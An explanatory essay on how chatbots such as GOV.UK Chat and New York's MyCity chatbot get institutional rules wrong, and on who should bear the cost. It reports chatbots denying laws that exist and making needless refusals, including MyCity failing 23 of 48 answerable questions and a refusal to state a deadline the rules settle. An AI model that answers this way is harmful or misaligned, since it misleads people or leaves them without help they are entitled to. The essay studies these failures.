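# Chatbots that answer questions about institutional rules, and how they get them wrong

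## What it takes to answer a question about a rule

An institutional rule is a rule that one body sets or applies within its own domain, such as a fare condition, a benefit threshold, a filing deadline or a degree regulation. People used to take questions about such rules to counters, helplines and search engines, but now take many of them to chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary language. Some institutions offer an official chatbot for questions about their own rules, such as GOV.UK Chat in the British government's mobile app. Other people ask a general-purpose assistant that the institution does not run, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots' underlying models on questions about UK public services and warn that the effects of a wrong answer can be "severe, negative, likely invisible". For example, someone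 who never claims a benefit because a chatbot wrongly ruled it out won't complain if they don't know the answer was wrong.

### The parts of a rule

Scholars of institutions use a scheme called the Institutional Grammar to break rules into parts. Frantz and Siddiki (2020), in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, divide a rule about conduct into an actor, an action, the object of the action, a word of force such as "must" or "may", the context in which the rule applies, and a consequence for breaking it. One of their examples, "Organic farmers must commit to organic farming standards", states no condition, so they read it as holding "under all conditions". That convention suits a scholar coding one sentence at a time, but it is risky for anyone who has only one sentence of a longer rulebook, because the condition may be stated elsewhere.

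Legal rules often have an unusual logic, in which a conclusion can follow from half the text and fail once you read the rest. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), a paper on a programming language for statutes, works through section 121 of the US tax code, which covers profit from the sale of a home. The first paragraph exempts the profit if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A reader who stopped there would think the whole profit was tax-free. But the next paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000. Later paragraphs raise the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet three conditions, and cancel the exemption for anyone who used it on another sale in the past two years. Drafters put the general case first and the exceptions later by design, and Merigoux and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere in US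 law and in other legal systems.

An exception may be in a different document from the general rule. At UC Irvine, the chemistry department closes its laboratory courses to changes after week 1, a week earlier than its other courses, and announces this on its own website.

Rules also give some words special meanings. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the deadline for dropping a class depends on whether the class is "impacted", meaning it has too few seats for the demand, as determined by a faculty committee. The Daily Bruin (2019), the student newspaper, counted 173 impacted classes, including most laboratory courses. Under Upper Iowa University's *Course Withdrawal Policy*, a student "withdraws" only after the period for dropping courses has closed, so "Can I drop this?" and "Can I withdraw from this?" can have different answers on the same day.

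The answer can also depend on who is asking. Under UCLA's *Undergraduate Study List Deadlines and Fees*, a student in the College of Letters and Science can drop a nonimpacted class in week 6 online and without a fee. An engineering student must file a petition and pay $20 to drop the same class that week.

Answering a question about a rule also requires knowing when and where the rule applies. An Act of Parliament usually gives its starting date near the end, and often its definitions too, according to Law Wales' *The layout of an Act*. Ministers may make a regulation on one date and bring it into force on another. The UK's official legislation website records those dates separately and tags every provision with the parts of the UK it covers, according to its *data reuse documentation*.

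Finally, whoever states the rule must have the authority to do so. Brandeis University's *University Bulletin (2025-2026)* (2025) states that instructors "are not authorized to override enrollment deadlines". The heading of the University of Pittsburgh's *Course Withdrawal* (2005) gives the issuing office and the effective date. An answer that copies one sentence from the middle of such a document leaves out the office and the date.

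### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Older official chatbots follow a script. *Using chatbots and webchat tools*, British government guidance from 2020, describes menu-based chatbots, in which the user picks from fixed options, and keyword chatbots, which react to particular words in a typed question. A fully scripted chatbot gives only answers that a person wrote in advance, so it cannot answer a question that nobody foresaw. A scripted answer can still be wrong or out of date, but everyone who gets it sees the same text, and one edit corrects it.

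Current chatbots run on a language model, which writes each answer from scratch. Developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labeled true or false. The model learns statistical regularities, which work well for things that follow a pattern, such as spelling. A pet's birthday, which is OpenAI's example, follows no pattern, so the model can only guess at it.

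*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, makes this precise by considering a set of statements, half valid and half plausible errors. The probabilities that the model assigns to the statements are used to sort them into valid ones and errors. The paper proves that the model's rate of producing errors is at least about twice the rate of mistakes in this sorting. A simpler bound applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage of training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

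A small college's deadline for laboratory courses resembles a birthday. It may appear on a single web page, and no one can work it out from other facts about the college. The bound does not mean that every finished chatbot must make errors, though, because developers train the model further before release, and a model that replies "I don't know" makes no error.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for relevant passages, and the model composes its answer from them. GOV.UK Chat works this way, and its developers instruct the model to ignore its training data, according to the official record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025). The model still picks a response strategy for each question instead of following "a fixed decision path" like a scripted chatbot, according to the team's own account, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

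### Five bad answers to one question

Suppose a university lets students withdraw from a course without penalty until the end of week 6, except in laboratory courses, where the deadline is the end of week 3. After the deadline, a withdrawal counts as a fail. In week 5 a student asks a chatbot, "Can I still withdraw from a course without penalty?" The answer is yes for a history seminar and no for a chemistry laboratory, so the chatbot should give both deadlines or ask which course the student means.

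Suppose the chatbot replies, falsely, that the week 6 limit applies to every course, including laboratories. A chemistry student who relies on this answer and withdraws gets a fail, but might have passed by staying in the course. Davis explains in *Course Withdrawal Dates at Community Colleges* that at Northern Virginia Community College, for example, a withdrawal doesn't affect the grade average, while an F lowers it and can lead to academic probation and a cap on the number of courses a student may take.

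Suppose instead the reply is "You can withdraw without penalty until the end of week 6." The university's regulations contain that sentence, but the chemistry student who acts on it still gets a fail. This is an omission error. The statements are true, but the answer leaves out a condition, exception or threshold that changes the result. Such an answer can be grounded, meaning that the passages given to the model support every claim in it.

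Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) discusses a case that The Times reported when GOV.UK Chat launched in May 2026. Someone asked what would happen to tax-free childcare if an income of £99,000 rose by £1,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that the person would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. Eligibility ends when expected adjusted net income, which is not the same as salary, goes over £100,000. The chatbot's conclusion may have been right for this person, but it didn't tell them that they were at the edge of a threshold.

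The reply "You have until the end of week 10" would be correct at Quinnipiac University, which allows withdrawal until then in a 15-week semester. At the invented university, a history student who believes it might wait for a midterm grade in week 8 and find that the deadline had passed two weeks earlier. The harm comes well after the conversation, and the student may not trace it back to the reply.

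Last year's rule can also cause the opposite harm. Suppose the limit used to be week 4 for all courses, and the chatbot replies that the student is too late. That happens to be right for the chemistry student, but the history student stays in a course they could have left freely, and perhaps fails it. Nobody files a form and no office turns anyone away, so the university is unlikely to notice the mistake.

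Outdated rules can remain online after they change. In winter 2022, UCLA let students drop classes much later than usual because of the omicron wave, and an assistant dean told the Daily Bruin (2022) that the change was temporary. The registrar now lists week 2 as the deadline for dropping impacted classes for free. An answer based on the 2022 article could lead a student to miss that deadline, then have to pay $20 for a petition and get a note on their transcript.

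The chatbot might also reply that it cannot advise on academic decisions and that the student should contact the registrar. This reply contains nothing false, and it does the chemistry student little harm because the limit has already passed. But the history student has less than two weeks left and may spend them waiting for an email. Majithia and colleagues point out that declining to answer, or abstention, keeps incorrect information from people, but too much of it leaves them to find everything out for themselves. Here the refusal is needless because the regulations settle the question. If they left it unclear whether a course with two laboratory sessions counts as a laboratory course, the chatbot would be right to send the student to the registrar.

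### Local rules and general norms

A local rule is the one that applies to a particular person at a particular institution, place and date. In the invented example, the local rule this year at this university is week 3 for the chemistry student and week 6 for the history student. A general norm is what most comparable institutions do on the same matter, or what people commonly expect.

In the United States, the limit for course withdrawal may normally be about 60 percent of the term. Davis traces this limit to federal student aid. A student who leaves before that point may have to return some of the money, while one who leaves after it has earned the full amount. All 23 colleges in Virginia's community college system use the 60 percent mark, and Franklin Pierce University's *Course Withdrawal Policy* sets the limit at 60 percent or week 10 of a 15-week semester. These examples are too few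 to establish a norm, and Davis also found colleges that allow withdrawal until 80 percent of the term or the last day of class.

Norm substitution, which is not an established term, means stating the general norm when the local rule is different. An example is telling a student "You have until the end of week 10" when their university has a different deadline. The student cannot tell whether the model reproduced one university's policy or blended hundreds of them, so the definition depends only on what the answer states.

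Withdrawal deadlines are less random than birthdays because many universities set similar ones, so a model that lacks the local rule may well give the common one. Whether models do this, and how often, is an empirical question. If they do, the errors will be concentrated at universities with unusual rules. A student at Franklin Pierce who is told "week 10" gets a correct answer, and a chatbot that misinforms nearly everyone at the few exceptions could still score well across a hundred universities.

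### Why a fluent answer gives no sign

All of these replies would be equally well written. The model has thoroughly learned the patterns of grammar and tone, so it gets them right whether or not it gets the week right. A precise answer isn't necessarily correct either. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often overconfident and specific, such as "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would be honest. A guessed "end of week 10" looks just like a date from the registrar's table.

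Training after the first stage can strengthen the effect. Developers use human ratings to shape a model's answers, and raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Most tests also give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing pays. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions:

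| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

Ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often as the other model. Both models are old now, but the incentive remains wherever developers rank models this way.

The model may still have usable information about its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. This helps the student only if the model expresses its doubt in the answer, but Majithia and colleagues found that the models they tested hardly ever replied "I don't know".

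Better calibration would help less with omission errors. A model can correctly assign full confidence to the statement that students may withdraw until the end of week 6, because the regulations contain that rule. A chemistry student who checks the statement against the regulations will find the rule, but has to keep reading to reach the exception for laboratories.

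## Three views on whether institutions should offer these chatbots

An institution may have to decide whether to offer a chatbot knowing that some of its answers will be wrong and that users can't tell which. Some people say it should, because the chatbot already serves the public better than search pages and telephone queues. Others want the chatbot to point people to the rule, without stating it, until tests show that its statements are accurate. A third group cares most about who pays when an answer is wrong. These views can overlap. Someone can think that GOV.UK Chat is a good service and that the government should pay for the chatbot's mistakes.

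### Better than searching and waiting

The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat, and its launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), contrasts the chatbot with what people had before, which was searching through 80,000 pages of guidance. Often no single page has the whole answer. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) gives the example of a new parent who asks what help is available. Three departments offer help, and the chatbot brings the information together in one reply. A parent who searched page by page would first have to know which departments to look under.

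The other alternative is the telephone. According to a UK government press release from May 2026, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, some call centers take around 100,000 calls a day, and research suggests the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. That would leave staff more time for complicated cases. Telephone service can be very bad. In 2021, staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, answered 11 percent of the calls they received, according to *Automated Agencies*, by the law professors Blank and Osofsky (2023). Some taxpayers hired companies to keep dialing for them.

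Having no answer also does harm. According to the press release, retirees often don't claim what they are owed because they don't know about it or find the process daunting. A chatbot that is sometimes wrong could still leave these people better informed than guidance they never open. This is probably the best argument for the first view, because it accounts for the harm from having no answer as well as the harm from wrong ones.

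The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) acknowledges that the chatbot "can make mistakes". New users see a message encouraging them to double-check, answers link to the guidance behind them, and the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice". The team also describes it as "an additional choice", and the press release promises that helplines will remain. Comparing the chatbot with a telephone queue is fairest if people can still phone. *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries*, from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, finds it unclear whether the government means the chatbot to add to other forms of contact or replace them.

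Many people would ask a chatbot even if institutions didn't offer one. The launch announcement cites figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, in which 54 percent of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31 percent a year earlier. In ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, two of the developers contrast their chatbot with ChatGPT, saying that theirs draws on GOV.UK, so "users can trust the answer comes from government".

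Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, made the bolder argument that a chatbot could stay online while the city fixed its errors. The city launched the chatbot in October 2023 for business owners, who dreaded losing hours of work to searching for information, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023). The following spring, reporters found it telling businesses to break the law. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, reported that Adams admitted it was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. "You can't stay in a lab forever," Adams said, according to StateScoop. He said he gave the reporters' whole story to the city's team and told them to fix the problems, according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

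This point has some merit, because the public asks questions that testers don't think to check. In the Government Digital Service's first pilot, some users got no answer because they phrased their questions in ways the chatbot could not answer with confidence. The developers then had it ask clarifying questions.

But an institution can learn from real users without exposing everyone to the early mistakes. The British team recruited about 10,000 people for that pilot and 641 for the next. It then released the chatbot to all users of the app in March 2026 but did not publicize it until May. The team had written earlier, "We're not moving fast and breaking things," according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*. New York also called its chatbot a pilot, but left it open to every business owner while repairing it, with a stronger warning. The Markup's *Mamdani to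 kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to end it.

### Point to the rule until the accuracy is shown

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, called Adams's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Stoyanovich told Offenhartz that the city was releasing software "that is unproven without oversight". A business owner who is fined for following a wrong answer has in effect tested the software for the city at their own expense, without having agreed to do so.

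Official status makes this worse. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told Offenhartz that people give government "a different level of trust". The British developers see that trust as an advantage over ChatGPT, but it also makes people more likely to act on a wrong answer. A general warning doesn't help much, since it applies equally to right and wrong answers.

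In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the British public, recommends treating the chatbot's answers as signposts to the official guidance, not as definitive advice. It advises users to read the whole reply, follow the links, read the guidance and take screenshots. It says anyone with a complex tax question, or deciding whether to do something, should consider whether the chatbot is appropriate at all. LITRG gives this advice because taxpayers remain responsible for following the rules and may face a penalty for a mistake.

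LITRG advises users to treat the answers only as signposts. The second view is that institutions should design their chatbots to give only that kind of answer. Some already do. An official at one US agency told Blank and Osofsky that its tool sets out the criteria for eligibility but never tells users that they are eligible. Los Angeles's chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city carefully selected the content for its chatbots, which in 2024 did not use language models.

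The condition about accuracy comes from the Open Data Institute, a British research organization that helped create the CitizenQuery benchmark. The institute wants governments to test models rigorously before adopting them for public services, and to keep testing as new versions appear. Its director of research, Elena Simperl, argues that safe use requires knowing "where the technology can be trusted and where it cannot". She also wants chatbots to be open about uncertainty and to keep closely to official sources. Neither the institute nor LITRG opposes chatbots in public services, and LITRG calls GOV.UK Chat a useful starting point. The second view is stricter than either organization's position, and combines their caution with Stoyanovich's objection to releasing unproven software.

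It can be unclear what counts as stating a rule. At the invented university with the two withdrawal deadlines, a chatbot could link to the regulations, state both deadlines, or tell the chemistry student that it is too late to withdraw. A bare link can't misstate the rule, although it can lead to the wrong page or to last year's regulations. GOV.UK Chat's promise that it "does not attempt to provide advice" seems to exclude only telling the student that it is too late. Someone who holds the second view would also object to stating the deadlines, if a mistake could leave the student with a fail.

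A drawback of this caution is that students have to read the guidance themselves. People who find official guidance hard to follow get the least from a link to it, and they may be the ones who most need a chatbot. Supporters can answer that the restriction covers only questions where a mistake would have serious consequences, but it isn't always obvious which those are. The question about tax-free childcare and a £1,000 pay rise, for example, looks harmless at first. It is also unclear how accurate a chatbot needs to be. Stoyanovich, LITRG and the Open Data Institute give no figure, and a sensible one would presumably be lower for questions about a library's opening hours than for questions about a visa.

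### Whoever gives the answer should stand behind it

Both of these views leave much of the checking to the user. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took a different view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had misstated the refund rule for bereavement fares, though its reply linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal held that the airline "is responsible for all the information on its website", whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

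Under this reasoning, an institution may have to pay for its chatbot's errors, so it has a reason to look for them. It can then choose whether to improve the chatbot, restrict its topics or switch it off. It can also check for errors much more easily than its customers can, because it has the rulebook, the records of past conversations and staff who know the exceptions.

Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky make a related argument about government. They studied automated guidance across the US federal government for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure. These tools work in different ways. Emma, an assistant on the immigration service's website, identifies the topic of a typed question and returns information about it. The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant asks a series of multiple-choice questions, then gives an answer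 that seems personal.

Blank and Osofsky found that these tools share a feature they call simplexity, which occurs when the government explains the law in clear and simple terms without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to remove it. For example, an explanation might leave out an exception that is still in force. The tools may also present unsettled law as settled, or add the agency's own interpretation.

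For example, when a permanent resident asked whether they could travel, Emma replied, without asking about the trip or the traveler, that residents are free to travel abroad and that trips of less than a year usually don't affect their status. The word "usually" is the only sign that some travelers face a different result, and Blank and Osofsky worry that such replies lead some people to think they can leave and return without risking their residency. Many cases of simplexity are omission errors, but the term also covers an agency presenting its own reading of a disputed law as the only one.

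Simplexity doesn't depend on a language model. Lawsky points out in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* that the programs in this research choose which prewritten text to return. Staff had vetted those texts, and one official told Blank and Osofsky that the tool was therefore incapable of giving a "wrong" answer. But vetting can only establish that a text is a fair summary for most people, not that it fits the person who receives it. Officials also felt pressure to keep answers "super concise" because they believed people don't read. A chatbot that runs on a language model could do better by asking a question first, but its designers will feel the same pressure to be brief.

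In *Simplexity*, a chapter of their later book, Blank and Osofsky (2025) treat this as a central feature of automated guidance. The book's last chapter, *Conclusion* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025), describes a trade-off between representing the law accurately and making it accessible. On that account, some simplification is necessary for people to understand the law, and the question becomes who should bear the consequences when it misleads someone.

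At present, the user usually bears the loss when a chatbot misleads them. The law professor Cauble (2025) discusses an employee who uses the IRS tool to find out whether the cost of an MBA is deductible. The tool mentions a decisive restriction only as an afterthought. An employee who misses it and claims the deduction can't get better treatment than the law allows by showing that they relied on the tool. Someone with a good tax lawyer is much less likely to be in this position. Blank and Osofsky also point out that the government may well challenge people who claim too much, but nobody tells people when they claim too little. Hickman (2021), reviewing an earlier article by the pair in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Simplexity*, accepts that automation holds "great promise" for overstretched agencies but calls their account an "important cautionary tale".

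Blank and Osofsky's remedy depends on what the tool does. If it gives everyone the same statement, they would let people who reasonably rely on that statement hold the agency to it. If the answer depends on details that the user enters, they would protect the user only from penalties, because people could enter false details to get the answer they want. A chatbot that answers based on someone's description of their circumstances would mostly fall under this weaker protection, so the user would still owe the tax or go without the benefit. The stronger protection may also be narrow, since they justify it for statements "that do not conflict with formal law", which would seem to exclude the most obvious errors.

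They also want agencies to give users a record of the conversation and to date the information. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) reports that the Administrative Conference adopted 20 recommendations from this work, but not the proposal that agencies be bound by their guidance, at least to the extent of not penalizing users who follow it.

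Blank and Osofsky still do not oppose the tools. In *How Should the Government's Automated Legal Guidance Evolve?*, they reject the idea that automated guidance is "all good or all bad" and expect it to become indispensable. But they think the stakes are rising, and their *Automating Federal Agencies* describes proposals by the Trump administration to replace many federal workers with automated systems such as chatbots. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University warned in Offenhartz's article that a city that replaces a person with a chatbot loses accountability and gets nothing in return.

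One worry about this view is that liability could lead institutions to withdraw useful services. Under strict liability, an institution would pay for every harmful wrong answer, however careful it had been. A free chatbot brings in no money from the people it helps, so the cheapest response might be to answer fewer questions or none. Fear of error already seems to have some of this effect. One official told Blank and Osofsky that the pressure to get answers right made agencies reluctant to use technologies that might bring risk. They cite the same fear as a reason the IRS tool covers so few questions and looks "almost purposely archaic". The agencies were this cautious even though users had no legal right to rely on the answers. People who get no answer from the IRS may well ask ChatGPT, which the IRS does not control.

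That is a good argument against strict liability, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal didn't impose strict liability in Moffatt. It asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. It is hard to decide what reasonable care means for an operator who knows that some answers will be wrong. If courts treated every error as proof of carelessness, the result would be close to strict liability. Protecting taxpayers from penalties also costs an agency little, because it gives up the penalty but still collects the tax.

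### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement is about facts, and the last question is one of principle:

1. How often are the answers wrong, and how much do the mistakes cost? The first view can live with errors if they are rare and mostly harmless. The comparison has to include general-purpose assistants, because people who can't ask an official chatbot may ask one of those.
2. Does retrieval from the rulebook cure the errors? The case for GOV.UK Chat leans heavily on its use of official pages. If a model still goes wrong with the right page in front of it, a link to that page is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Universities, with their scattered exceptions, are a hard test.
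3. Do models put general norms in place of local rules? If they do, a good average score on the kind of test that the Open Data Institute wants would not reassure an institution with unusual rules.
4. Do users check the answers, and how do staff compare? Links and warnings protect only the people who act on them. On the other side, it would be strange to demand an accuracy from chatbots that no helpline has ever reached.
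5. Who should bear the loss? Even a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes than staff will mislead someone. That person can bear the loss as the price of a service that helps many others, or the institution can bear it and spread the cost. A company would spread it among its customers and shareholders. A government would spread it among taxpayers, and by honoring a wrong answer it might give one person something that the law denies to everyone else.

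## What official government chatbots have got wrong

Official chatbots are a good starting point for looking at how often chatbots get rules wrong, because the government that runs the chatbot also publishes the rules. New York City and the British government each built one that draws on official web pages. New York's became notorious for giving illegal advice and lasted less than two and a half years, while GOV.UK Chat went from pilots to a national launch. Yet their accuracy figures are surprisingly close.

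### New York's MyCity chatbot

When New York City announced the chatbot in October 2023, it promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. The city's auditors say the chatbot launched in September. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. A small note on its page warned that it might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page also suggested checking answers against the links provided, but the chatbot often provided none.

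The Markup is a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology. In early 2024 its reporters, working with the local newsroom THE CITY, asked the chatbot the sort of thing a shopkeeper, employer or landlord might want to know and compared the replies with the law. They published the results on March 29. Some of the worst replies are below, including two that a housing lawyers' group found in its own test:

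| Question | The chatbot's reply | The law in New York City |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No. A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it. |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though employers can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage. |
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. |
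| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days. |
| Is there any limit on residential rent? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilized apartments. |

The chatbot also suggested that a funeral home could hide its prices, which the Federal Trade Commission forbids. Reporters found similar errors when they asked in other languages.

Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, who found the errors about lockouts and rent, regards the rules on both as basic to the city's housing policy. She said the city should take the chatbot down if it couldn't run it responsibly. Most of the replies denied that a rule existed, which is worse than omitting it, because someone who believes the denial has no reason to keep looking. The reply about cash, for example, told restaurant owners that there were "no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept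 cash".

According to Quartz, the city's own website explains that landlords have been barred from discriminating by source of income since 2008. It isn't clear whether that page was among the 2,000 that the chatbot drew on, which were for businesses. If it wasn't, the chatbot should have declined to answer questions about vouchers.

Different people could get different answers to the same question. The chatbot once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, and it gave Quartz the right answer too. But when ten Markup staff members each asked, all ten got the wrong answer. The wrong answer was probably the usual one at that point, because if one in four askers had been getting the right answer, ten wrong answers in a row would have happened only about 6 percent of the time. Such inconsistency makes errors harder to find, because an official who tried the question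 once and got the right answer might have concluded that the reporters were mistaken.

The investigation didn't measure how often the chatbot was wrong overall, because the reporters looked for answers that could lead someone to break the law rather than sampling the questions people usually asked. A city spokesperson said the chatbot had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers", which could also be true. The Markup found it hard to know whether anyone had acted on a false answer. But the head of a restaurant association said a business owner had already alerted him to some of the errors, so they had reached the public.

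Within days, the city changed the page's warning to call the chatbot "a beta product" and tell visitors not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice", THE CITY reported. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it said they could.

The false answers also continued. Early that April, Offenhartz reported replies suggesting that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that businesses didn't have to compost. According to another reply, a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, as long as it assessed the damage and informed customers.

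Adams argued that the city could fix the chatbot while people used it. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that improved after early problems. But an employer who keeps workers' tips on the chatbot's advice may not learn of the mistake until a worker complains or an inspector visits, whereas a driver with bad directions finds out on arrival. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had set a much higher standard at a panel in March, when he brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government."

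The city later improved some of the answers and seems to have limited the kinds of questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup. In March 2025, the city expanded the chatbot to cover 311, its general information service. Auditors then examined the chatbot for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on December 30.

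The auditors found that trivial details could decide whether a person got an answer. When they asked whether a restaurant could put its trash 5 feet from the property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail once they moved the word "kid" to the end. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The auditors worried that this would disproportionately affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

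Many of the failures the auditors describe are needless refusals. The city's technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 about government services and programs, including who the mayor was. These refusals may partly be a side effect of the city's repairs, since a chatbot that declines more questions gives fewer illegal answers but also helps fewer people.

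The technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was over 95 percent accurate every week, with almost no hallucinations, meaning false or fabricated answers. The auditors objected that the office had calculated accuracy as a share of the prompts "recorded" instead of all the questions asked. For example, if people ask 100 questions, the system records 90 of them, and 86 of the answers are accurate, the office's method gives an accuracy of 96 percent instead of 86 percent. When the auditors used all the questions asked, the weekly figures for August 2025 fell to between 84.8 and 92.7 percent.

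The two sides also disagreed about complaints. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers thumbs up or thumbs down. Fifty of the ratings were negative. The auditors reported this as 71 percent dissatisfaction, while the technology office put negative feedback at around 2.25 percent of all responses. Fifty out of 2,200 is about 2.3 percent, so both figures may well come from the same fifty ratings. I wouldn't treat either as an error rate, because people who rate answers aren't typical, and someone who receives a plausible false answer may give it a thumbs up.

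The chatbot came to an end soon after the audit. At a press conference that Vice (2026) dates to January 28, 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani cited it as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and The Markup could not establish what it cost to maintain. Mamdani acknowledged that cutting it would not close the gap. His spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had read the reporting on the chatbot's errors and suggested cutting it to save money, so the errors played a part.

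By February 4, 2026, about 22 months after the first reports, the chatbot was offline and its page carried a notice that the beta test had ended. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) suggests that the city did not turn against AI in general.

### How GOV.UK Chat's developers score it

The British team had much more evidence before its launch. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version of GOV.UK Chat. In the second, 641 users of the government's app asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76 percent at its earliest benchmark to 90 percent, and credits its data scientists and improvements in the underlying models. The chatbot now answers 88 percent of the questions that government guidance covers.

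From the beginning, the GOV.UK Chat team has checked answers for missing information as well as false statements. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that experts assessed a sample of answers for accuracy and completeness. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* lists the six criteria the developers later settled on: factual accuracy, factual completeness, whether the answer keeps strictly to the official pages, relevance, reliability and the risk of inappropriate content.

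Much of the scoring is automatic. The team writes questions, each with an "ideal answer", asks the chatbot the questions, and has a language model compare the replies with the ideal answers. According to *DSIT*, two of the measures are factual precision and factual recall. Precision is usually the share of the facts in a reply that are right, while recall is the share of the facts in the ideal answer that the reply includes.

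If a university has a week 6 deadline for most courses and a week 3 deadline for laboratories, and the ideal answer gives both, a reply that mentions only week 6 has perfect precision but a recall of one half. Measuring recall is therefore a sensible way to catch omissions, but it works only if the ideal answer includes the exception. If the ideal answer didn't mention laboratories, the same reply would get full marks.

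A language model can also misjudge an answer, so people check samples by hand. The team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs in the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app study. Assessors call an answer accurate only if it "meets all the standards of published content". The team explains that an "inaccurate" answer has often dealt with some parts of the question but not others.

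The chatbot answers 88 out of 100 in-scope questions. If 90 percent of those answers are accurate, about 79 of the 100 questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one, and 12 get none. The Government Digital Service doesn't state that the 90 percent applies to answered questions, but that is the natural reading. With only 88 questions answered, 90 can't have accurate answers unless the team counts some refusals as accurate.

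The nine inaccurate answers could be very different from one another. Where official guidance doesn't fully cover a question, the developers have the chatbot give a "partial" answer that points to the most relevant pages. An answer that leaves out an exception with no warning is worse than one the user knows is partial, because the user won't know to look for the rest. A plainly false answer may be worse still. The published accuracy figure combines all of these, so we can't tell how many of the nine are dangerous.

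Even a small error rate affects many people in a national service. In the seven weeks between the quiet release in March 2026 and the official launch in May, users asked more than 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service saw the same performance as in its recent pilot. If every question had been in scope, roughly 1,300 answers would have been inaccurate. The real number was probably lower, because some questions would have been out of scope.

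The team also reports that 73 percent of app users found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. These figures come from a survey with 45 responses and do not measure accuracy, since a person can be very satisfied with a clear, quick answer that is wrong.

### What outside testers found

LITRG, which publishes tax guides, asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions in May 2026. Some of the answers were good. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, the chatbot correctly replied that this was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income. It added that other circumstances could still require a return, and explained how the tax authority collects tax from people who don't file one.

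It did much worse on a question about giving a house to a sister. The chatbot replied that no capital gains tax, the tax on an asset's rise in value, would be due. The law generally treats a gift as if the owner had sold the asset at its market value. Someone who bought a second home for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000 may therefore owe tax on a gain of about £100,000. A person who relied on the chatbot could give the house away and only later discover the bill, with no sale proceeds to pay it from.

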